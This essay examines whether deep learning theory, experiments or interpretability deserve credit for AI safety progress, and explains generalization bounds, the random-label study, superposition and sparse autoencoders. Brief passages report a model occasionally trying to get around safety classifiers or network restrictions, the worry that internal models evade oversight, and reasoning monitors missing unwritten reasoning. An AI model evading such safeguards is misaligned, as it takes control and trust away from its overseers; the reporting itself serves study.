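# Crediting AI Safety Progress to Theory, Experiment or Interpretability

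## What a claim of credit consists of

Deep learning theory aims to explain or predict how neural networks train and how well they perform on new data. AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or behavior their developers did not intend. Researchers disagree about whether deep learning theory has made AI systems any safer. Some instead credit controlled experiments on networks, or interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network. The disagreement is only partly about facts. People who accept the same history of who published what and when can still give opposite answers, because they count different things as theory, as progress, or as proof that one led to the other.

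### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. An image classifier takes in pixel values and puts out a label such as "cat" or "dog". A language model takes in text and puts out a probability for each possible next token, a word or piece of a word. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, break any such system down into four components: an architecture, which fixes how the function is built up from simple operations; a dataset; a task, in the form of a number called the loss that is high when the network does badly on the data; and a learning rule. The simplest learning rule is gradient descent:

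$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta^{(t)})$$

Here $\theta^{(t)}$ stands for all the weights at step $t$, $L$ for the loss, and $\nabla L$ for the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size. Training repeats this small downhill step many times.

Researchers can observe the whole training procedure and record every weight and gradient. Simon and colleagues argue that the obstacle to a theory is complexity. Hundreds of billions of weights interact as the network processes trillions of tokens, so nobody can tell the result just by looking at the equation.

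Developers train chatbots in stages, two of which Nguyen describes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*. During pre-training, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token. Later, during post-training, developers fine-tune it on instructions and reward the behavior that human raters prefer.

Developers lower a network's loss on the training data as a means to generalization, which is success on new examples. They usually estimate generalization on a test set kept out of training. A network that has memorized its training examples and fails on new ones has overfit. Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020), in *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?*, frame the central puzzle as what anyone can infer about performance on unseen data from performance on the training data. A similar question arises in safety, since a model that behaves well in its developer's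 tests will later encounter situations that the tests did not contain. Nguyen points out that existing theory often cannot specify in advance when a network will stay reliable, and that there is no robust general criterion for when an input lies outside what the training data covered.

### Theorists, experimenters and interpretability researchers

A theorist tries to derive how networks behave. The classical product is the generalization bound, which Lawrence Chan, an AI alignment researcher, explains in a short history of the subject (Chan (2026), in *The paper that killed deep learning theory*). Take the whole class of functions that a learning method could produce, and measure how complicated that class is. A bound then states that, with high probability, every function $h$ in the class satisfies

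$$\text{test loss}(h) \le \text{training loss}(h) + B$$

where $B$ grows with the complexity of the class and shrinks as the number of training examples grows. If the class is simple enough for the amount of data, good training performance guarantees good test performance. For neural networks the guarantee came out empty. On the standard complexity measures, Chan notes, a network with even 100,000 weights should have been useless on new data if the bounds were anywhere near tight, and by the mid-2010s networks with tens of millions of weights were outdoing every other method at recognizing images.

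An experimenter changes something and measures what happens. In 2016 Zhang, Bengio, Hardt, Recht and Vinyals took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced the correct labels with random ones. Ordinary networks with ordinary training still reached nearly zero training loss, and took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as with the true labels. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network learned to reproduce 95.2 percent of the random labels it had trained on. Performance on new images was no better than chance, because the random labels had no relation to the images. The same architecture and learning rule can therefore generalize with one set of labels and only memorize with another, so a measure of complexity that ignores the data cannot explain why networks generalize.

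An interpretability researcher starts from the finished network and looks for the computation inside it. For example, researchers took apart small networks trained on clock arithmetic, where 9 plus 5 makes 2, and found that the networks represent numbers by Fourier features, in effect as angles around a circle, and add by combining the angles. In mechanistic interpretability, the most ambitious form of this work, researchers try to explain a network's behavior by its internal features and computations. Simon and colleagues compare mechanistic interpretability to biology and the mathematical study of training to physics.

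Real projects mix these kinds. The random-label study was an experiment, but it also included a small theorem that a two-layer network with $2n+d$ weights can fit any labeling of $n$ points in $d$ dimensions. Two of the study's authors had earlier published a theoretical account of generalization that the experiment undercut. People also disagree about how much the word "theory" covers, and at least three definitions are in use.

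### What safety practice includes in 2026

Safety practice is what developers and evaluators do to make AI systems safer. The most detailed public descriptions are system cards, the documents that companies publish alongside new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, covers a long list of activities:

- post-training aimed at making the model act on a written set of values
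- tests of whether its capabilities cross thresholds of catastrophic risk, such as giving people with basic technical training significant help in making chemical or biological weapons
- protections for a model treated as having crossed that threshold, among them classifiers that screen use in real time, a bug bounty program and security against theft of the weights
- an automated audit of the model's behavior, and monitoring of its use inside the company
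- outside testing by the UK AI Security Institute
- white-box analyses, meaning studies of the model's internals, as a check on how far to trust the rest of the assessment

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes how the company assesses and mitigates the kinds of risk that California and the European Union now regulate. It applies to models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models it uses only internally, where the concern is that a model might get around oversight. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) calls its older Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve corporate ones. Some researchers want developers to also produce safety cases, which *Clear,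 Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

Most of these activities consist of testing, screening and monitoring. Nguyen argues that in AI such procedures substitute for understanding, whereas in aeronautics they are based on it. If he is right, safety practice can improve for years without any advance in theory, so a large body of safety practice is no evidence either way about what theory contributed. Anyone assigning credit has to trace the connection between theory and practice case by case.

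### The four parts of a claim

Any claim that "research X produced safety progress Y" has four parts: the kind of research X is, the outcome Y, the link between them, and the period covered. People rarely state all four when they argue. Chan made such a claim in the discussion under his review of Simon and colleagues, writing that toy models of superposition have arguably been more productive than all of deep learning theory, because at least one leading AI company uses techniques derived from them in production (Chan (2026), in *Quick paper review*). A toy model is a deliberately simplified system, and in superposition a network stores more features than it has dimensions. The techniques are variants of the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite another network's activations as a sparse combination of many features.

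The claim puts toy models outside deep learning theory, which many theorists would dispute. It treats production use as the outcome and relies on the word "derived" to link the work to that outcome. It has no stated period. If toy models count as theory, the same sentence describes theory's best success instead of an embarrassment for it.

An invented example shows how much a claim of credit depends on each of its parts. Suppose that in 2021 a theorist proves, for a simplified two-layer network, that memorized training examples leave a recognizable signature in the network's activations. An engineer at an AI company reads the proof and builds a detector. In 2024 the company starts running the detector on every model before release, to catch private data that the model might repeat to users. Someone will conclude that theory produced safety progress if they count a proof about a simplified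 network as theory and a check in routine use as progress, accept the engineer's word that the proof led to the detector, and consider the years 2020 to 2025.

The events in this story stay the same, but whether theory gets credit for them depends on how the claim is defined. If only theorems about full-size networks count as theory, the credit disappears. If the definition of theory stays generous but progress means fewer leaks of private data, the claim fails for lack of evidence, because nobody compared leaks before and after. If the link must be counterfactual, meaning that the company would have had no detector without the proof, the claim fails again, because a colleague of the engineer had already found the same signature by trial and error and was about to build the same thing. Finally, if the period under review stops at the end of 2023, it includes a theorem but no safety progress.

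### Outcomes, and the ways research reaches them

"Progress" can mean at least four outcomes, and a piece of research may achieve only one of them. Better understanding is the easiest to achieve. The random-label experiment, for example, ruled out a whole family of explanations. A usable tool is one that other people can apply, such as the SAE. Use in deployed systems means that developers apply the result when they train, test or monitor models that the public relies on. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it used interpretability methods, including SAE features, to help assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6.

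A measured reduction in harm is much rarer, because it requires comparing systems with and without the contribution. In a modest example of such a comparison from the Opus 5 card, the model handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions placed ahead of each conversation on the company's website than without them. Even that result concerns test conversations, not injuries or crimes prevented. Elsewhere, Anthropic reports that fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions contained attempts by the model to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions or, more rarely, to gain illegitimate access to a service. That figure is useful, but without a comparison we cannot tell which research, if any, kept the rate low.

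A method's inclusion in a system card does not prove that the method works well. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique of an earlier Anthropic card, found some verdicts more confident than the methods behind them warranted. For example, monitoring a model's written reasoning misses whatever the model never writes down, and the AI evaluators came largely from the same model family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The critique does not conclude that the model was unsafe, but it gives a reason to record whether developers use a method and whether the method reduced harm as separate findings.

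Transfer happens when a research result enters safety practice, through channels that include tools, predictions and concepts. Tools are the most visible because software leaves a record of code and citations. A prediction transfers when it lets developers know something before they spend money to find it out. Nguyen describes how researchers use formulas fitted to earlier training runs to forecast a large model's final loss before committing resources to it. A comparable safety prediction would forecast a dangerous capability before anyone trained the model that has it. A concept transfers by changing what people look for. Someone who believes that networks store features in superposition has a reason to search for meaningful directions in the activations instead of single neurons, and can do so without using any equation from the original work.

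A result can also earn credit by giving researchers a reason to abandon an approach. Chan considers the random-label study the nearest thing to a single paper that killed classical deep learning theory, since it gave people grounds to stop looking for bounds of the old type. A *Technical Perspective* published with the study in *Communications of the ACM* instead credits it with asking why networks do not overfit, a question that has become central to deep learning theory. Both accounts can be true, since researchers may take up a new question after the same result leads them to drop an old approach.

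Credit for closing a line of work is hard to assign. A commenter on Chan's review argued that the sophisticated theory of 2026 deserves thanks for failing to connect with leading models, because that failure gives researchers reason to study the structure of data instead. Chan agreed that if theory had failed so completely as to rule out the learning process as the explanation, the people who demonstrated this would deserve credit. He denied that it had failed to that extent, and added that researchers had begun leaving the field between 2016 and 2018, well before the newer work could have discouraged them. Whether a negative result earns credit thus depends on who was still pursuing that line of work when the result appeared. Its effect is hard to measure because projects that nobody started leave few traces.

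### What people use the record for

People cite past successes when they decide what to fund and what to work on. Simon and colleagues hope for a theory that would, among other things, give safety work rigorous foundations. They cite results already in use, such as rules for choosing training settings, as reasons to join the effort. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) draws on another field's record, arguing that AI developers should want a scientific understanding of neural networks because engineers needed one of steam engines to prevent disasters. Chan also favors much more investment in theory, but would be skeptical of any theory meant to explain a great deal until it offers a clear new insight or striking empirical results.

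Chan's change of mind shows how directly a tally can change the advice a researcher gives. A few days after his critical review, he published *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. He had learned that maximal update parametrization (μP), a set of rules for carrying training settings over from small networks to large ones, grew out of a longer research tradition than he had realized, whose predictions had been confirmed in practice. Much of his pessimism came from believing that no such tradition existed. He now planned to point mathematically minded newcomers to that work first, where he used to shrug and offer a couple of tentative suggestions.

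A reader objected that μP seemed unlikely to lead to any deep understanding relevant to safety, and Chan agreed that μP by itself was not relevant to safety. His one exception was that it might steer people away from an older toy model in which a network's internal features never change during training, but he doubted that safety researchers had been using that model. So although μP improved his opinion of theory and changed what he tells students to read, it would add almost nothing to a count of safety progress.

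## Three definitions of deep learning theory

Dmitry Vaintrob, who researches theories of very wide networks, commented under Chan's history of the field that he was not sure what Chan counted as "deep learning theory." The term currently has at least three meanings. The narrowest includes only theorems. A middle definition includes any mathematical account that predicts how training will go, and a broad one adds experiments and interpretability.

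### Theorem-based theory

In *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, Chan describes the deep learning theory of 2016 as an attempt to extend statistical learning theory to deep networks and to derive generalization bounds that would explain how those networks perform in practice. Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of when a rule fitted to a sample also works on cases outside the sample. Chan uses the term "deep learning theory" more loosely when he writes about 2026.

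Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, lay out the parts of such a bound. A learning method returns some function $h$ from a class $H$. For a neural network, $H$ contains every function that the network computes at some setting of its weights. The training examples and all later examples come independently from one unknown distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Write $L_S(h)$ for the share of the $m$ training examples that $h$ mislabels, and $L_{\mathcal{D}}(h)$ for the probability that it mislabels a fresh one. The guarantee then reads

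$$\Pr_{S\sim\mathcal{D}^m}\Big[\,|L_S(h)-L_{\mathcal{D}}(h)|\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } h\in H\,\Big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest gap allowed between the two error rates, and $\delta$ is the chance of drawing a sample so unrepresentative that the guarantee fails. The guarantee must hold for every $h$ because a learning method chooses its function after seeing the sample, and it may choose one that does well only on those examples. A guarantee about a single function fixed in advance would not cover that choice.

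When $H$ is finite, a short textbook argument gives $\varepsilon$. For one fixed function, the probability that the two error rates differ by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. Multiply by the number of functions $|H|$ to cover all of them, set the result equal to $\delta$, and solve:

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H|+\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

The random-label experiments include a network with 1,649,402 weights and a dataset of 50,000 training images. If each weight is stored in 32 bits, the network can compute at most $2^{52{,}780{,}864}$ different functions, so $\ln|H|$ is about 36.6 million and $\varepsilon$ is about 19. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 would take about 1.8 billion images.

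For infinite classes, theorists replace $\ln|H|$ with a measure of capacity, most often the VC dimension. This is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way using two labels. A guarantee of the form above that holds for every distribution exists exactly when the VC dimension is finite. Capacity can differ greatly from the number of parameters. For example, the family of curves $\sin(\alpha x)$ has one parameter but infinite VC dimension. A more elaborate version of the theory allows a rich class if the method trades some fit to the training data for simplicity. Practitioners do something similar through regularization, such as weight decay, which penalizes large weights.

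By 2015 theorists knew that counting weights didn't work and were trying other measures. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro based one on the size of the weights. Hardt, Recht and Singer used stability, meaning how little the trained network changes when one training example is removed or replaced. Chan, who entered the field as an undergraduate in early 2016, remembers cautious optimism that someone would find the sense in which real networks are simple.

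### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues want a theory of the training process itself, and of the internal representations, final weights and performance that it produces. They call it learning mechanics. It differs from the 2016 program in preferring accurate predictions of average behavior to guarantees that cover the worst case, and it mostly describes aggregate quantities, as the theory of gases does. They cite five lines of evidence that such a theory is emerging:

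1. Some simplified settings have exact solutions. If every nonlinear operation is taken out of a network, only a product of matrices is left. In 2014 Saxe and colleagues showed that such networks learn the components of a task one after another, starting with the strongest correlation between inputs and outputs.
2. Very large networks simplify in the limit. As layers become infinitely wide, one way of scaling the output leaves the internal features almost frozen during training ("lazy" learning), while another lets them adapt to the data ("rich" learning).
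3. Simple formulas fit some measurements, among them the scaling laws that relate a model's loss to its size and its data.
4. Theorists can separate and explain some hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training. For example, doubling both the learning rate and the number of examples per step, while halving the number of steps, leaves the course of training nearly unchanged. μP also belongs here.
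5. Different systems behave alike. Image generators with different architectures turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures.

A regularity called the edge of stability illustrates what Simon and colleagues mean by a mechanics. When gradient descent uses the whole dataset at each step, the sharpness of the loss (its greatest curvature) typically rises and then hovers near $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. A bowl-shaped loss $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda x^2$ with curvature $\lambda$ shows where this value comes from. Each step multiplies $x$ by $1-\eta\lambda$, and once $\lambda$ exceeds $2/\eta$, that factor falls below $-1$ and $x$ swings from side to side with growing amplitude. Real loss surfaces are not perfect bowls, and Damian and colleagues later showed how the swings push the weights toward flatter regions, which lowers the sharpness again. Theorists still cannot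 explain quantitatively why the sharpness rises in realistic networks.

Simon and colleagues also want the mature theory to have seven qualities. It should be fundamental, starting from a first-principles description of training. It should be mathematical, and predictive in that simple experiments can check it. It should be comprehensive enough to treat training, representations and weights in a single picture, yet intuitive. It should be useful to engineers and safety researchers, and humble, with clear limits on where it applies.

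This definition leaves some room for argument about what counts as theory, because the five lines describe existing work and the seven qualities describe a goal that none of it has fully reached. Fitted formulas that nobody has derived count as theory if everything in the five lines does, but not if theory must have the first quality.

### The science of deep learning

Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, uses "science of deep learning" to mean the effort to understand deep learning systems and how they learn concepts. In his view, researchers should propose a precise hypothesis about a phenomenon and test it until they are reasonably certain whether it is true. The hypothesis can be verbal, as long as it is clear enough for two people to agree on an experiment that would count for or against it. Interpretability is a large part of the program. The program also includes studying what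 fine-tuning changes inside a network and whether researchers can predict some of a model's capabilities from facts about its training, before examining the model.

Hobbhahn then narrows the program to work relevant to safety. He accepts that comparing SGD (stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples) with Adam, a more popular learning rule, might fall under the name, but he sees only a vague connection to safety. Simon and colleagues include the question of what makes a good learning rule among ten open directions for the field.

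People use the label "science of deep learning" differently even when they discuss the same proposal. One critic of Hobbhahn's agenda thought that safety researchers would do better to work on mechanistic interpretability instead, although Hobbhahn regards it as a core component of the science of deep learning. Simon and colleagues apply the label to attempts to systematize a practice of trial and error, and discuss mechanistic interpretability separately, as a neighboring discipline. The choice of definition affects the question of credit. On Hobbhahn's definition, the science of deep learning includes interpretability, so nobody can ask which of the two has contributed more to safety.

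### The random-label experiments

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, reported random-label results for several networks. Guessing is right 10 percent of the time on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, and 0.1 percent of the time on ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 in a thousand classes. Without explicit regularization the networks scored as follows, in percent correct:

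| Network and dataset | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| One hidden layer of 512 units, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.53 | 59.80 | 95.20 | 0.11 |

The networks also fitted images of pure random noise. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted an increasing share of the CIFAR-10 labels, training accuracy stayed perfect while test error rose steadily to the 90 percent expected from guessing.

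The first row of the table shows how weak a bound that ignores the labels has to be. To be valid, it must allow the same gap between training and test error for the true labels as for the random ones. The gap was about 90 percentage points with random labels, so the bound must allow at least that much for the true labels, where the actual gap was 14 points. Such a bound may be correct, but an engineer could conclude from it only that a network with no training errors will be wrong on at most nine new images out of ten.

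Rademacher complexity, a popular alternative to VC dimension, is almost a mathematical description of the same experiment. For $n$ inputs $x_i$ and functions that answer $+1$ or $-1$, it is

$$\hat{\mathfrak{R}}_n(H)=\mathbb{E}_\sigma\left[\sup_{h\in H}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i h(x_i)\right]$$

where each $\sigma_i$ is a coin flip worth $+1$ or $-1$. The formula picks out the function that best matches the flips and averages its success over all possible flips. A class that can match any random labeling scores 1, the maximum, and the resulting bound is useless. Stability fails for another reason. In the strict version that Hardt, Recht and Singer used, it is a property of the learning method alone, so it cannot differ between true labels and random ones.

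Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that the experiment also rules out defending the bounds on the grounds that training reaches only a simple class of the functions in $H$. If that were so, the network would have failed to fit the random labels, and there would have been training error.

Regularization did not fix the problem with the bounds either. The small Inception network scored 89.05 percent on the CIFAR-10 test images with weight decay and randomly cropped training images, and 85.75 percent with neither, so most of its ability to generalize came from something else. On ImageNet, a network with two regularizers still fitted 91 percent of the random labels. The one exception was AlexNet with weight decay, which failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10. The result does not rule out bounds that take the data into account, for example by measuring how far examples lie from the boundary between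 classes.

### Whether the random-label paper is theory

Besides the training runs, the paper contains a piece of analysis and a small theorem that $2n+d$ weights are enough to fit any labeling of $n$ points. The proof projects the points onto a line, which takes $d$ weights, and places one unit's threshold just before each point, which takes $n$ more. Along the line, each point switches on one more unit than the one before, so the last $n$ weights can be solved for one at a time. The theorem is about networks, but it is not a generalization bound, and on Chan's wording for 2016 it falls outside the field. He calls it extraneous, given how strong the experiments are.

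The analysis concerns linear models with more weights than training examples, where infinitely many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. If SGD starts from zero, every step adds some multiple of a training example to the weights, so the final weights are a combination of the examples. Only one such combination fits all the labels, and it is the solution with the smallest norm, or overall size of the weights. This analysis is very close to the first line of evidence for learning mechanics, because it solves a simplified setting exactly and shows which solution SGD reaches.

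Zhang and colleagues then checked whether a small norm explains good generalization. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this kind of solution had an error rate of 1.2 percent and a norm of about 220. When they preprocessed the images, the error rate fell to 0.6 percent but the norm rose to 390. They concluded that the norm explains only a small part of generalization. Sterkenburg and colleagues object more generally to explanations of this kind. The classical theorems connect generalization to the simplicity of a class of functions, but many newer explanations are based on the simplicity of the individual function that training selects. They know of no theorem that connects this kind of simplicity to generalization.

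The training runs are hard to classify. They prove nothing, so they are not theorem-based theory. They also provide no mathematical account of training, so under the middle definition they are something for learning mechanics to explain. They easily fit Hobbhahn's definition. The paper's main contribution is therefore an experiment within the broad science of deep learning, and I would not stretch the other two definitions to cover it. But the experiment depended heavily on theory. It is close to measuring Rademacher complexity on a computer, and without the bounds, the same results would have been evidence only that large networks can memorize.

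Philosophers of science have two accounts of what a theory is, and these help to identify what the experiment by Zhang and colleagues discredited. One account treats a theory as a set of statements, ideally axioms and everything that follows from them. The other treats it as a family of models, which are idealized systems that certain real systems are supposed to resemble. Theorem-based theory fits the first account and the solvable settings of learning mechanics fit the second, but the experiment itself is not a theory on either. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that no experiment could contradict the theorems of statistical learning theory. The theorems remain true, but deep networks don't meet their conditions. If the theory is only its theorems, then Zhang and colleagues refuted nothing. If it also includes the claim that successful networks resemble the low-capacity learners in the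 theorems, they refuted that claim. The second account better explains why theorists changed direction.

### Earlier disputes over the boundary

The statistician Leo Breiman made a similar distinction in 1995, in an essay about refereeing papers for NIPS, the leading conference on neural networks. He thought the field needed far fewer theorems and more "inquiry", by which he meant sensible efforts to find out what is going on, including simulations, simplified analogies, comparisons of methods and the occasional useful theorem. He wanted to know, among other things, why neural networks with very many parameters do not overfit. Zhang and colleagues studied the same question two decades later, mostly through inquiry in Breiman's sense.

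In December 2017, Ali Rahimi accepted an award at the same conference for earlier work with Recht, and said in his speech that machine learning had become alchemy. He asked for simple experiments as well as simple theorems, so he was not arguing for theorems alone. Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, strongly objected. He argued that inventions have usually come before the theory that explains them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics, and that it would be wrong to abandon working methods because theory has not caught up. Both men accepted that theory lagged behind practice, but they disagreed about how much that mattered.

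Researchers still compare deep learning to alchemy. Simon and colleagues cite Rahimi and write that work with large models "remains more alchemy than science", though they also use the steam engine as a reason to expect a theory. Nguyen calls much of the experimentation in AI alchemical too, but he holds that researchers can predict a system's behavior by finding a reliable regularity as well as by deducing it. He also separates experiments that test a prediction from the more common kind that explores and reports the results. The random-label study was nearer to the first kind, since the researchers expected training on meaningless labels to visibly fail or slow down substantially, and were surprised when it did not.

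### Whether learning mechanics aims too low

Chan accepts that the classical program failed, but he told Vaintrob that its replacement, learning mechanics, has "dropped the level of ambition so much as to be uninteresting". In *Quick paper review* he compares learning mechanics with the more ambitious kinds of interpretability. He writes that it offers no hope of understanding the algorithm a particular network has learned, and so cannot serve as a rigorous tool for auditing one. He adds that it does not even try to cover all of deep learning.

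Chan judges learning mechanics by two standards, the 2016 program and interpretability. Learning mechanics does give something up relative to the 2016 program, since a worst-case guarantee would be more useful to a safety engineer than a good prediction of the average. But the guarantees theorists actually had for large networks were vacuous, so what was lost is mostly an aspiration. Learning mechanics does look modest next to interpretability, but the old bounds would have looked no better, because a bound on test error doesn't identify which algorithm a network uses.

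Simon and colleagues had already answered this kind of criticism before Chan wrote. They expect a full account of language models to take a long time. They defend "local theories" of small parts of a system, which can be useful well before anyone combines them. The rules for scaling training settings, for example, are already useful. They also think a theory should leave out most details, just as a map as large as the world would be useless.

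Vaintrob defends partial theories with a thought experiment in which people before the Second World War fear that the sun will destroy the earth, and ask physicists whether it will. The physicists had rough heuristics for how hot bodies glow, an exact treatment of the hydrogen atom, theories that held only in certain limits, and instruments for reading spectra. No single piece explained the sun, but the pieces eventually grew into a theory that did, so a critic would have been mistaken to conclude that physics was on the wrong track. Vaintrob sees solvable toy models, infinite-width limits and interpretability tools as pieces of the same kind.

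Chan replied that the physicists were much further along than this suggests. By the mid-1930s they knew that the sun consists of hydrogen and helium. They had a good idea of its energy source, because four hydrogen nuclei weigh about 0.7 percent more than the helium nucleus they can form. They had also described two kinds of remnant a star might leave. Deep learning theory in 2026 has statistical regularities, Chan says, and perhaps a rough counterpart to the remnants in its infinite limits. It has almost nothing to match the composition or the energy source, which for deep learning would be how training produces capable systems. He prefers a comparison with Lord Kelvin, who calculated an age of about 20 million years for the sun when the evidence from biology required hundreds of millions. Kelvin knew nothing of radioactivity or relativity, and more work with the theory he had would not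 have helped.

Chan admits that Vaintrob could draw a better argument from the same history. In 1935, further research on pure quantum mechanics might have looked irrelevant to the sun, yet physicists later needed it to work out the rate of fusion. Partial theories sometimes grow into complete ones, but sometimes they lack an idea that refinement won't supply, and the analogy doesn't show which kind deep learning has. Vaintrob also claims, more tellingly, that mean-field theory, one theory of infinitely wide networks, reproduces the algorithm that networks learn for clock arithmetic, while the "lazy" theory does not. A theory that can do this explains something about the mechanism inside a network, which is what Chan found missing. However, some of the work Vaintrob relies on was unpublished. Conversations with Vaintrob helped change Chan's mind, as Chan described in *Maybe I was too harsh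 on deep learning theory (three days ago)*.

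## Whether toy models count as theory

Work on a toy model usually mixes derivation with experiment and ends with someone inspecting the finished network, so it does not fit neatly under any of the three definitions. The most important case for AI safety is the superposition model. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), mostly at Anthropic, built it in *Toy Models of Superposition* to explain why many neurons in real networks are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Such a neuron is hard to interpret because its activity has no single meaning. The researchers suspected that networks represent more features than they have neurons, and wanted to see whether ordinary training could produce this in a system small enough to understand completely.

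### How the superposition model works

A feature is some property of the input, such as a floppy ear in a photograph or a mention of a particular person in a text. Let $x$ list the strengths of $n$ features. The model squeezes this list into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to reconstruct it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

Each column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction in which the model stores feature $i$. Multiplying by $W^\top$ reads a feature back by measuring how far $h$ points along that direction. The biases $b$ are adjustable constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes the squared error, weighted by the importance $I_i$ of each feature:

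$$L=\sum_x\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x_i')^2$$

The data are synthetic. Each feature is zero with probability $S$, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues used 20 features and 5 dimensions, with each feature 30 percent less important than the one before. A model without the ReLU always stored only the five most important features. The model with the ReLU did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them in overlapping directions, beginning with the less important ones. In a smaller run with five features and two dimensions, the model stored two features at right angles when the features were dense. At 80 percent sparsity it stored four, in two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

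To explain why the ReLU makes such a difference, Elhage and colleagues adapted the analysis of linear networks that Saxe and colleagues published in 2014. Without the ReLU, the loss behaves like

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1-\|W_i\|^2)^2+\sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2$$

The sum on the left shrinks as the model represents more features. The sum on the right measures interference, the false signal that one feature produces in the reading of another when their directions overlap. In a linear model, interference always costs at least as much as an extra feature gains. With the ReLU, when a single feature is active at full strength, the interference becomes

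$$\sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i+b_j)^2$$

and a negative overlap costs nothing, because the ReLU sets the false signal to zero. That is why pairs of opposite directions appear first. In the pentagon, neighboring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by about 0.31, so the model needs negative biases to push these small false signals below zero. Trouble remains when several features are active together, which seldom happens if they are sparse.

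The group also tested whether a network can compute with features in superposition. They trained networks with 40 hidden neurons to output the absolute value of 100 features. An exact solution needs two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons can handle only 20 features exactly. When features were active at least 30 percent of the time, each neuron handled a single feature. As features grew rarer, some neurons became polysemantic, and at 0.1 percent all of them were highly polysemantic. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced parts of the work from an early draft.

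### Two features in one dimension

The smallest interesting case has two features and one dimension, and we can work it out by hand if the features are equally important. Suppose each feature is active with probability $p=1-S$, independently of the other, and uniform on $[0,1]$ when active.

The model can store both features with weights $(1,-1)$ and no bias. Then $h=x_1-x_2$, and the two outputs are $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$. If only one feature is active, both outputs are exactly right. If both are active, the output for the larger feature is too low by the value of the smaller, and the output for the smaller is zero. Each output is therefore wrong by the smaller value. The square of the smaller of two uniform random numbers averages 1/6, so the expected cost is

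$$p^2\cdot 2\cdot\tfrac{1}{6}=\frac{p^2}{3}$$

Alternatively, the model can store one feature perfectly, with weights $(1,0)$, and always guess the mean of the other, which is $p/2$. The cost is then the variance of the neglected feature:

$$\frac{p}{3}-\frac{p^2}{4}$$

Sharing the dimension gives a lower loss than storing one feature whenever $p$ is below $4/7$. At $p=0.1$, the loss is about 0.0033 with sharing, compared with 0.0308 for storing one feature.

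This compares two chosen solutions without finding the best one. The weights $(1,-1)$ are not the best opposite pair. At $p=0.1$, making both about 0.7 percent larger lowers the loss slightly, from 0.00333 to 0.00332. Elhage and colleagues likewise compared a few natural candidates as they varied the sparsity and relative importance of the features, and found that the best candidate changed abruptly. Tom McGrath of DeepMind then solved the two-feature case exactly, though without biases, in a comment published with the paper. He found a solution they had missed, in which both weights are close to $1/\sqrt{2}$ and the model does not distinguish the two features. When both features are always active, this solution outputs their average for each and has a loss of $1/12$, the same as storing one feature and guessing the mean of the other. McGrath also found that the best weights sometimes shift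 smoothly where a comparison of fixed candidates suggests a jump.

### Where sparse autoencoders came from

If a network stores features in overlapping directions, known as superposition, an interpretability researcher has to recover those directions from the activations. Elhage and colleagues described this as a fairly standard problem in sparse coding, which means writing each data vector as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. They expected it to be a major engineering challenge for a large language model, because the data would form a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens. They also suggested training networks without superposition, or changing networks to make the features easier to recover. Their interest was in safety, since someone who could list every feature of a network could start to argue that certain features play no part in certain computations,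 and so that the network will not do particular harmful things.

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, tried the sparse coding route later in 2022. Their SAE turns an activation vector $h$ into a longer list of feature strengths $f$, then rebuilds $h$ from a dictionary $D$. Training minimizes

$$\|h-Df\|^2+\lambda\sum_i|f_i|$$

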